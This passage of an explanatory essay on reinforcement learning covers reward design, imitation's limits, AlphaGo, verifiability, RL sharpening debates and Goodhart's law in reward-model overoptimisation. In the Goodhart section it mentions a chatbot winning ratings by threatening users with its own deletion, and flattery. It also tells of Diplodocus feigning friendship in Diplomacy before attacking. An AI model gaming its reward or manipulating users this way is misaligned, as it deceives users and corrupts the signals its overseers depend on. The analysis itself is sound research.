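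This problem is easy to fix by adding the robot's direction to what it observes. The same fix can be applied to personal relationships, but it may need much more memory. Whether an apology is welcome or strange depends on whether there was a quarrel, and whether a birthday present is thoughtful may depend on something the other person mentioned months earlier.

### One treat and two children

In a well-known example, which Schwarz attributes to the economist Mark Machina, a sensible parent seems to violate Independence. A mother has one treat, which she can give to her daughter Abbie or her son Ben. She would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright, because that is fair. Economists have argued about the conflict between fair chances and fair results since Peter Diamond described a similar paradox in 1967, according to *On the fair division of a random object* (2019).

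Suppose first that she thinks it equally good for Abbie or Ben to get the treat. By independence, she can replace Ben with Abbie in any lottery without making it better or worse. If she does this in the coin toss, Abbie gets the treat whichever way the coin lands. So the toss should be exactly as good as giving the treat to Abbie, but she prefers the toss.

The same problem arises if she has a favourite. Suppose she thinks it slightly better for Ben to get the treat. Then, by independence, giving it to Ben is at least as good as a coin toss that gives each child a 50% chance, but she still prefers the toss. If Abbie getting the treat has a utility of 10 and Ben getting it has a utility of 12, the toss has an expected utility of 11. No other utilities would rank the toss first, because an average can't be higher than both of the numbers that go into it.

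The standard reply is that this description of the outcomes leaves out how the child came to get the treat, which the mother cares about. "Abbie gets the treat because she won a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abbie gets the treat because her mother picked her". If the mother values the first kind of outcome at 12 and the second at 10, whichever child gets the treat, then the toss is worth 12 and she is obeying all the axioms.

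Bowling and colleagues' framework allows for this automatically, because a history includes actions such as tossing a coin. A Markov reward also works as long as the coin is still on the table. The step "see heads, give the treat to Abbie" can have a different reward from "see tails, give the treat to Abbie", so the mother can't get the extra reward by tossing the coin and then ignoring it. If she puts the coin away before giving the treat, the reward will have to depend on some memory of how it landed.

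I think this reply is right about the mother, but someone could use it to excuse almost anything.

Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. He could remove the cycle by insisting that tea when the alternative is coffee is a different outcome from tea when the alternative is juice. If people may redescribe outcomes however they like, the axioms rule nothing out. So the reply needs a restriction, such as that two outcomes count as different only if there is a good reason to care about the difference. Developers also face a practical difficulty, because a reward can include fairness only if somebody realises that fairness matters and puts it in.

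### A reward for copying the ideal

A reward for doing exactly what a superhumanly kind person would do is useless to a developer who doesn't already know what that person would do. It is easy to write down, though, and the same formula works for almost any behaviour. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. Let π* be the policy of an ideally kind or inventive agent, so that π*(h) is what this agent would do after history h. Then define the reward for taking action a after history h as:

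r(h, a) = 1 if a = π*(h), and 0 otherwise

A system can get the maximum reward only by doing what the ideal agent would do at every step. If the developer uses a real human's policy instead, that human's ability becomes the limit. Suppose a chess program gets a reward whenever it plays the move that Magnus Carlsen would have played. An exact copy of Carlsen would get a perfect score, and a program that found a better move would get 0 for it. AlphaZero's reward of +1 for a win has no such limit, because the rules of chess determine who won, however good the moves were.

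A reward can exist in principle without anyone knowing how to build it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that describing the squirrel's behaviour as maximising "survival" doesn't tell anyone how to build a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

### Several rewards at once

Vamplew and colleagues mainly object to using a single number. Animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and company, and people also care about things like equality and loyalty. Silver and colleagues say that one reward can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a weighted sum can never select certain reasonable compromises.

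Suppose a family can hire one of three babysitters. Ann scores 10 for fun and 0 for help with homework, Bob scores 0 and 10, and Cat scores 4 and 4. Many parents would hire Cat, but no weighted average of the two scores would rank her first, because hers is always 4 and either Ann's or Bob's is always at least 5.

A defender of single rewards can answer that the score need not be a weighted sum. It could be the lower of the two marks, which is 4 for Cat and 0 for the others. This works, but is awkward when rewards arrive step by step. If Cat scores 4 for fun and 0 for homework on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday, the lower mark is 0 on both days, even though her totals are 4 and 4. The system has to either hold back the reward until the end of the week or keep track of both totals.

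Strict priorities are another difficulty. A parent might say that no number of toys could make up for any risk to her child's life. This preference violates continuity, which requires some gamble between a toy and the child's death to be exactly as good as no toy and no risk. Vamplew and colleagues note that a single number can't represent such a priority. But probably few people have such priorities, since parents drive their children to toy shops despite the small risk of a fatal crash.

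Bowling and colleagues show that limits cause trouble too. Suppose a passenger wants the fastest journey whose average accident risk is at most 2 in a million. A careful taxi takes 30 minutes with a risk of 1 in a million, a fast taxi takes 20 minutes with a risk of 3 in a million, and a train takes an hour with no risk. She prefers the careful taxi because the fast one is over the limit. Now suppose that, whichever taxi she chooses, there is a 50% chance she will take the train instead. The fast option's average risk falls to 1.5 in a million, which is within the limit, and it is quicker on average, so she switches to it, violating independence. She could avoid the problem by trading risk against time at a fixed rate instead of setting a limit, but that would be a different goal.

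Vamplew and colleagues recommend giving a system several separate rewards. It could then learn good policies for many different trade-offs, adapt quickly if people's priorities change, and explain which objective it sacrificed. These advantages are real, but the system can only follow one policy at a time, so somebody still has to choose the trade-off later. They also concede that a system with a single reward could in theory develop several internal ones, as animals did under natural selection. Their argument is therefore stronger as design advice than as proof that a single reward can't produce a capacity.

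### Goods that nobody can rank

Choosing a trade-off assumes that there is a right one, or at least an acceptable one. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan question this in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They point out that writing down a Markov reward means accepting completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared, which rules out goals that include incomparable goods. Their examples are happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. They also quote the philosopher Ruth Chang, who says that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass.

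Being unable to compare two things is different from thinking them equally good. Suppose one father is very gentle with his son and another is very frank with his, and you can't say which is the better father. If they were equally good, any small improvement, such as one more bedtime story a year from the gentle father, would make him the better of the two. But most people still couldn't say which was better, which suggests that the two fathers were never equal and that completeness fails for this judgement.

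The person judging the two fathers isn't obviously making a mistake, so it is a weak reply here for defenders to say that people are often muddled. Bowling and colleagues make a similar point about the many experiments in which people choose irrationally, arguing that how people behave is separate from what their goals are.

A better reply is that giving up completeness has its own drawbacks. According to a proof in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), someone who can't compare some of her options has to give up at least one of several plausible principles. These include independence and the principle that you shouldn't prefer one lottery to another unless at least one prize in the first is better than at least one prize in the second.

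Defenders can also say that a machine has to act even when its designer can't rank the options. She could fill the gaps in her ranking arbitrarily, for instance by giving gentleness and frankness equal weight, and the machine might still behave sensibly. This is a good answer if the aim is to build a useful machine, but less helpful if the aim is to surpass the best human. Suppose training produces a machine that is 5 points gentler than the best human parent and 3 points less frank. The machine scores higher than the parent if the two qualities have equal weight, but lower if frankness counts double. It would be better under any weighting only if it were at least as good as the parent in both respects and better in one.

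## Getting a training signal that reaches past human performance

Even if everyone agrees on what makes one chess move, proof or bedtime story better than another, a developer still needs a training signal that ranks superhuman performance above performance that only matches the best human's. Training a model to copy people rarely provides one.

### Why copying people leads to human performance

A language model learns to predict the next word by giving each possible word a probability, and it does best when its probabilities match how often people use each word. The same is true of a program trained to copy people's chess moves. If 60% of players in a position find the right move and 40% blunder, a perfect imitator will also blunder 40% of the time. Blundering less would count as an error, because the objective is to match the players rather than to win.

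*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. Suppose each training example comes from an expert picked at random, and the system gives each answer as often as the experts do. Its expected score is then the average of the experts' scores. If three players would score 50, 60 and 70 on a chess test, a perfect imitator of all three would score 60 on average.

But developers can set the system to choose its most likely answer every time, which engineers call sampling at low temperature. In the chess position above, the imitator would then always play the right move, although it learned from players who found it only 60% of the time. In effect, this takes a vote among the people in the training data, which can be right more often than any one of them.

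### When a crowd beats its best member

Imagine 11 judges answering a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least six judges are. The probability that exactly k of them are right is:

P(k) = C(11, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11. There are 462 ways to choose six, which makes P(6) about 13.2%. The probabilities for seven, eight, nine, ten and eleven are 22.0%, 25.7%, 20.0%, 9.3% and 2.0%. These six probabilities add up to about 92%, so the group is much more reliable than any of its members.

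The gain depends on the judges making different mistakes. Suppose all 11 share a popular misconception that makes them wrong on 20% of questions. To be right 70% of the time overall, each judge must be right on 87.5% of the remaining questions. The majority will get almost all of those right, which brings its total to just under 80%. Adding more judges with the same misconception can't raise it above 80%. If the judges make all their mistakes on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each judge.

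Parents make both kinds of mistake. They lose their temper at different moments, so a system that copied the most common response to a spilt drink might be calmer than any one parent. But in the mid-twentieth century many parents put babies to sleep on their fronts, often on medical advice. This increases the risk of cot death, and a system that copied the most common choice among those parents would have repeated the mistake.

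Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained three models to continue written records of games from the website Lichess, with no reward for winning. The models saw only games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. At low temperature, the first two played at around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. Most of the gain came from playing much better in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote was removing occasional blunders.

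The third model didn't surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated one in more than random mistakes. They found less variety in the moves of the stronger players, which fits this explanation. It also means that voting may help least near the top of the human range, where it matters most for reaching superhuman performance. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors and say it is not evidence of solutions no human expert could devise.

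Later work found other ways for imitators to surpass the people they copy. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on simulated experts' statements about fictional people and places. Even when each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly. This works because the wrong answers are scattered. If 20 experts name the right capital and the other 80 name dozens of different towns, the right answer still gets the most votes.

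Even when experts share misconceptions, a model can do well if people write mostly about what they know, so that most of the text about law, for example, comes from lawyers. It can also combine facts that no single expert knows all of. Abreu and colleagues point out that a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky with equal competence, which hardly anyone can do. This breadth is superhuman, but the model may be no better than the specialists in each subject.

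### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, shows how a system can start from imitation and go beyond it. DeepMind first trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. At this stage, the network's objective was only to predict the amateur's move, which it learned to do 57% of the time.

Next they had the network play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, they adjusted it to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The new network beat the imitative one in more than 80% of games. They then used positions from self-play to train a second network to estimate who would win from any position. In a real match, AlphaGo took candidate moves from the imitative network, looked ahead through the likely replies, and evaluated the resulting positions partly with the second network.

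In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game was a "shoulder hit", which players learn to make on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver, who led the project, recalls in an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The network trained to imitate human players put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000, so a program that only copied people would almost never have chosen it. AlphaGo chose it because looking ahead suggested that it would help to win the game, and the move did help AlphaGo win.

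DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero (2017), learned without human games. It knew the rules and began by playing at random. Before each move it looked ahead, which usually led to a better move than its neural network's first guess. The researchers trained the network to make the better choice straight away and to predict the winner. The improved network then made looking ahead more effective, and the cycle repeated over millions of games. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A similar network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves but worse at winning.

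Joseki are standard sequences of moves in the corners of a Go board, which people refined over thousands of years. Silver says that during a 40-day training run, AlphaGo Zero discovered the joseki people use, then dropped some of them in favour of sequences nobody had known. Professionals now study the new sequences.

Self-play also gives the learner an opponent of equal strength. A beginner who played only against Lee would lose every game and learn little about which of her moves were better than others. Against an equally weak opponent she would win about half her games, and the opponent would improve as she did.

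A reward for winning can take a program past experts in social games as well. Dharna and colleagues describe Diplodocus, a program from Meta that plays a version of the board game Diplomacy without talking. In one game it repeatedly supported the units of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, although this served no tactical purpose. When Zijlstra took it as an offer of friendship and left himself slightly open, Diplodocus immediately attacked him.

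### The verifier's law and its exceptions

The rules of Go settle every game exactly and a computer can play millions of games, which gives Go a verifier that is hard to match elsewhere. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei proposes a general rule that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He considers a task more verifiable when people agree on what a good answer is, checks are fast and have little noise, many answers can be checked at once, and success can be measured by degree.

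Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Anyone can agree on the goal, and a computer can check and rank thousands of arrangements quickly. Even one better arrangement is valuable, whether or not the system can solve any other problem.

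Wei also argues that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to verify. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as he notes, benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular, so the record contains few of the tasks that would show whether ease of verification explains the success.

A safe with a 12-digit code is a counterexample to the short version of the law. The problem has a solution and each check takes a second, but a wrong code gives no hint about the right one. No learning method can do better than guessing, which would take about 16,000 years on average. The safe lacks Wei's fifth property, which is that solutions are easy to rank from worse to better. He says that when each result is only a pass or fail, developers can often average results over many problems, but that doesn't help with a single safe.

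Even all five properties may not be enough, because a system that improves its answers in small steps can get stuck, as natural selection may have with the appendix. In the hexagon problem, every small change to a good arrangement might make it worse, even though a completely different arrangement is best. AlphaEvolve can make larger jumps, so this is a reason to expect progress on some verifiable tasks to be slow rather than impossible.

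The law also has exceptions in the other direction. Language models learned to write fluent letters and hold conversations mostly by imitation, although nobody has a quick, agreed test of a good letter. These exceptions matter less here because imitation tends towards the human level, and the law is more convincing as a claim about exceeding that level.

### Judging what you could not have done

Judging a solution is often easier than producing one, as with a hard Sudoku, because the producer has to search through a huge number of possibilities and the judge only has to look at one. This difference disappears when no search is needed. For example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them.

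Judging work can also be harder than producing it. Checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* adds that a producer needs only one good solution, while a judge has to assess whatever comes up. A cook who has mastered one soup can win a competition with it every year, but she may be a poor judge of other people's curries.

The post also distinguishes information that a judge gets from outside, such as the answer key to a maths competition, from information that the system itself can supply, such as its working, a set of test cases or another model's criticism. Real judges have limited time, so they may be able to judge an answer only if they can follow a long calculation line by line. An ideal judge could in principle deduce everything in the working from the problem and the answer.

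Eventually a judge may be unable to tell two performances apart. Suppose a developer shows judges pairs of answers and rewards the answer they prefer. If each judge picks the better answer 60% of the time, their choices still provide a usable signal. If their mistakes are independent, the majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. But if each judge is right only 50% of the time, adding more judges doesn't improve accuracy. Better and worse answers then earn the same reward on average, and training stops improving quality.

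The result can be worse if the judges share a bias. People who can't tell which of two medical explanations is more accurate may consistently prefer the more confident one, in which case the system will learn to sound confident.

A thousand games between two superhuman chess programs can show which is better, even if grandmasters can't tell. No such contest exists for two robot nannies that are both more patient than any parent. Waiting to see how the children turned out would take 20 years, and their lives would differ for many reasons besides the nanny.

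### When a system never succeeds

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show why a system that always fails gets no signal from a common method for training language models. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The method then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

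advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and attempts with a negative one less likely. If one attempt out of eight succeeds, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. (A small constant in the real formula avoids dividing by zero.)

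*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model must already succeed at a simple task for reinforcement learning to improve it. The task was to produce a particular film quotation. One model, which already produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no visible progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A smaller model, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. Its smaller size might be part of the explanation, but models first trained to avoid the quotation also failed.

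They then gave partial credit based on how many letters someone would have to add, remove or change to turn the model's answer into the quotation. With this kind of reward, models could learn behaviour they almost never produced at first. But somebody has to know the quotation already to measure how close an answer is, so nobody can measure the distance to an undiscovered proof this way.

Programming tasks offer partial credit without requiring a known solution, because a program can pass some tests and fail others. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used this in puzzles about designing factories that sort robots by patterns of coloured tape. They invented a new notation for the puzzles, so the model couldn't have seen solutions before. At first it solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

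Training with a reward only for complete solutions made no progress. Giving partial credit for each test passed helped at first, but the model almost never passed every test. Sun and colleagues then used partial credit as a warm-up before rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

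Researchers disagree about whether results like this are typical. They agree that reinforcement learning makes language models more reliable. Some think it mostly makes a model more likely to give good answers that it could already give occasionally, while others think it can also create new abilities.

To test this, researchers usually compare a model before reinforcement learning (the base model) with the same model afterwards, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one but lowers it to 0 on the other. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model could solve only one.

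Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a large base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

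Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain these results, even with 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On one test, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. Luck is also unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, with pass@1 up by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64 down from 66.7% to 63.3%.

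Yue and colleagues found that a model could gain new abilities by copying the worked solutions of a stronger model. But the strongest model can't improve this way, because it has no stronger model to copy.

Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles are the clearest evidence on the other side, because the model went from no successes in 128 attempts to a success rate of nearly 100%. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model separate rules for changing a string of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two rules in a row. The model learned to combine pairs of rules it hadn't seen together, and even to apply longer chains. Training it to predict the next word on the same data did not have this effect. In an online summary of the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the sceptical result holds only for tasks that the base model already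 does well.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied models that can search for information. Some questions required two searches in order, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each question, the base model solved 77 out of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81. The two models did equally well in mathematics, which the training didn't cover.

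The gain of four questions is weak evidence. The trained model solved five questions that the base model couldn't, but failed one that the base model solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. A comparison with imitation is more convincing. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model to imitate expert searches on the same training questions, and it solved only 73. Reinforcement learning succeeded on nine questions where imitation failed, and failed on one where imitation succeeded. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

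*KARL* (2026) describes another search system, which did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. That gain is more than a small improvement in reliability, but the base model might still catch up with a thousand attempts.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a good explanation of the disagreement. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps, so they knew exactly what the models had seen before reinforcement learning. No form of reinforcement learning they tried improved pass@128 on problems of that length. But training on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%. Training on problems with 17 to 20 steps worked less well because the models almost never solved them.

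On this account, Yue and colleagues found sharpening because they tested tasks the models already knew well. Earlier training can also matter in other ways. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning expanded a model's abilities when it came straight after general training on text, but only sharpened them when the model had first studied correct solutions to the same questions. *Select and Improve* (2026) disagrees with Yuan and colleagues about combining skills. In its experiments, reinforcement learning helped a model progress from two-part problems to longer ones, but only if the model had already seen some two-part examples.

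Cai and colleagues used this idea of working at the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never, gave it worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. Across five models, the base model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed 38 that the base models could solve. Ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered the average pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. But the worked solutions came from a teacher, so the gains weren't due to reinforcement learning alone.

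The sceptics' results do not show that reinforcement learning stops at the human level. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, so its superhuman play could not have come from sharpening what people had taught it. Even sharpening could surpass people if a base model occasionally produced something better than any human could, such as one brilliant proof in a million attempts, and a verifier could pick it out. As a model becomes reliable on problems at the edge of its ability, it may also start to solve harder ones occasionally, and those successes provide a signal for the next round of training.

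It is harder to train models to find solutions that need a wholly new idea. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved familiar mathematical skills but left accuracy near zero in most settings that called for a different strategy. Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness when models wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. The models handled more frequent collisions and some new combinations of moving parts, but usually failed when the motion was different in kind, as when a ball bounces in a perfectly repeating pattern. These were small models, and larger systems have since written proofs that mathematicians had failed to find, so the failures are better evidence about particular training methods than about a permanent limit.

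## When the score rises and the capacity does not

A training signal that starts out accurate may become less accurate as training goes on. This problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, attribute the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

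Suppose a developer wants to make a chatbot kinder than any human. She can't measure kindness directly, so she asks users to rate how kind the chatbot's replies are. Training needs more ratings than users will give, so she trains a second network, a reward model, to predict them. She then optimises the chatbot for high predicted ratings. A reply can now score highly without being kind, either because users misjudge kindness or because the reward model predicts their ratings wrongly.

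### Four ways a proxy fails

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified. A proxy can fail because of noise (regressional Goodhart), extreme cases (extremal Goodhart), broken causal links (causal Goodhart) or gaming (adversarial Goodhart).

Ratings are noisy because they depend partly on the user's mood. The highest-rated of many replies is therefore likely to be both kind and lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where kindness and noise are independent and both follow bell curves:

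expected extra kindness = extra rating × variance of kindness ÷ (variance of kindness + variance of noise)

If kindness and the rating's error have equal variance, a reply rated 2 points above average is only 1 point kinder on average. Average kindness still rises with the rating, but by less than the rating suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since the developer can correct for it with ordinary statistics.

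A score that tracks quality in ordinary cases may fail in extreme ones. When someone has missed a bus, a reply with two sympathetic sentences is usually kinder than a reply with none, but one with two thousand would be a nuisance. A reward model trained only on ordinary replies may still score the longest one highest. Gao and colleagues have seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The online essay *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives an example from evolution. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to nutritious food, but people can now make food that tastes better and is worse for them.

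Optimisation can raise a score without raising the capacity when the two are correlated only because something else affects both. For example, people may be more relaxed at weekends, so they write more openly, which makes it easier for a chatbot to reply kindly, and they may also give more generous ratings. Ratings and kindness would then be correlated, but if the chatbot asked for ratings only at weekends, its average rating would rise without its becoming any kinder.

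Gaming means exploiting the way the score works. A chatbot could get five-star ratings by telling users that its developers will delete it otherwise. Flattery is a milder version. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* points out that typical training data doesn't separate helping people from getting them to say you helped. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

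### Choosing the best of n replies

The developer can use her reward model without retraining the chatbot. She has the chatbot write n replies to each message, and sends the user the one with the highest predicted rating. This is best-of-n sampling, and a larger n means more optimisation pressure.

Researchers usually measure the pressure by KL divergence, which compares the probability of each reply before and after optimisation. For each reply, take the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the replies that the optimised system gives. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the KL is 0. The usual formula for best-of-n sampling is:

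KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, we rank all possible replies from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, so that the original chatbot is equally likely to produce any rank u. Choosing the best of n multiplies the probability of a reply at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹. The best replies become n times as likely, and the worst become very unlikely. The logarithm of this ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Averaging it over the chosen replies, for which ln u averages −1/n, gives the formula.

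Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL. If a chatbot can only say yes or no, with equal probability, selection can at most double the probability of one answer, so the true KL never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), however large n is. But the formula is almost exact when the chatbot is very unlikely to write the same reply twice, as with long replies.

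Gao and colleagues measured what this pressure does to true quality. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. True quality rose at first and later fell, while the small models' scores went on rising. For best-of-n sampling, this curve fitted the results:

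R = d(α − βd)

R is the improvement in true quality, measured in standard deviations, and d is the square root of the KL. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's failures then reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully on values up to 60,000.

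Here are the results for α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative values rather than measured ones:

| Replies to choose from (n) | KL | d | Improvement in true quality (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = α/2β = 2, when the chatbot writes about 147 replies, though 10 replies already give 83% of the maximum improvement. With 24 million replies, the winning reply is no kinder than the chatbot's first attempt, and with more it is less kind.

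The height of the peak, α²/4β, matters most for going beyond the best human. Here it is 1 standard deviation, so if the kindest human's replies are 2 standard deviations better than the chatbot's average, no value of n will match them. The developer would need a better reward model. Halving β, for example, would double the height of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve, with its own values of α and β:

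R = d(α − β ln d)

This curve falls more gently than the one for best-of-n sampling. Quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, compared with exactly twice for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also used much more KL for the same improvement, so KL is useful for measuring pressure within one method but not for comparing methods.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, so removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. But a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

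Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the improvement depends on M, the number of human comparisons the reward model learns from. In their theory, the greatest possible improvement is roughly proportional to the square root of ln M or of the KL, whichever is smaller, so once the KL exceeds ln M, more pressure can't help and may do harm. In their experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of ln M fitted the results well, although for the smallest reward model ln M itself fitted almost as well.

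If the formula is right, the peak improvement grows very slowly with more data. Doubling it would mean raising M to the fourth power, for instance from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The theory assumes that the quality of one reply reveals nothing about that of another, whereas a reward model can learn general lessons, such as that people dislike mockery. But the experiments used real reward models, and the improvement with more data was still slow.

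### Why the shape of the error matters

Optimising a score harder doesn't always lower true quality. The outcome depends partly on how often the score is wildly wrong. Thin-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, are almost never many times larger than usual, but heavy-tailed errors occasionally are, just as a few people are thousands of times richer than average.

Suppose kindness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and compare two reward models. The first makes bell-curve errors, also with a standard deviation of 1. The second is perfectly accurate for 9,999 replies out of 10,000, but gives the remaining one a random bonus of up to a million points. The table shows the average true kindness of the reply with the highest score:

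| Replies to choose from | Bell-curve errors | Rare, enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The second reward model is better for choosing among a few replies, because few replies are unlikely to include one with a faulty score. But among 100,000 replies, about ten have faulty scores. The reply with the largest bonus gets the highest score, though it is no kinder than average. A developer who tested both models on a thousand replies would choose the wrong one for heavy optimisation.

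*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the score's errors are thin-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no ceiling, stronger optimisation can raise quality without limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings quality back to its original average.

Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how far the system has moved from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not work when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that once in a billion replies, the original chatbot produces nonsense that scores a million. If training raises this to once in 10,000, the average score rises by 100, but the chatbot is no kinder than it was. The penalty is tiny because the chatbot behaves as before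 99.99% of the time, so the KL divergence is only about 0.001.

A high correlation between score and quality does not give much protection either. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, selecting more strictly than the top 14% may be counterproductive even if the correlation is 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors instead follow a bell curve, their approximation implies that a score with a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until selection reaches about one reply in 50 billion.

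Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two openly available reward models looked mostly thin-tailed. This is reassuring, but it seems to conflict with the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments were not independent of quality. Suppose ratings are exact for very kind and very unkind replies but erratic for ordinary ones. The highest ratings will then nearly all go to ordinary replies that were overrated by chance, even though no single error is enormous. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory that doesn't assume independence.

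### Systems that gamed their scores

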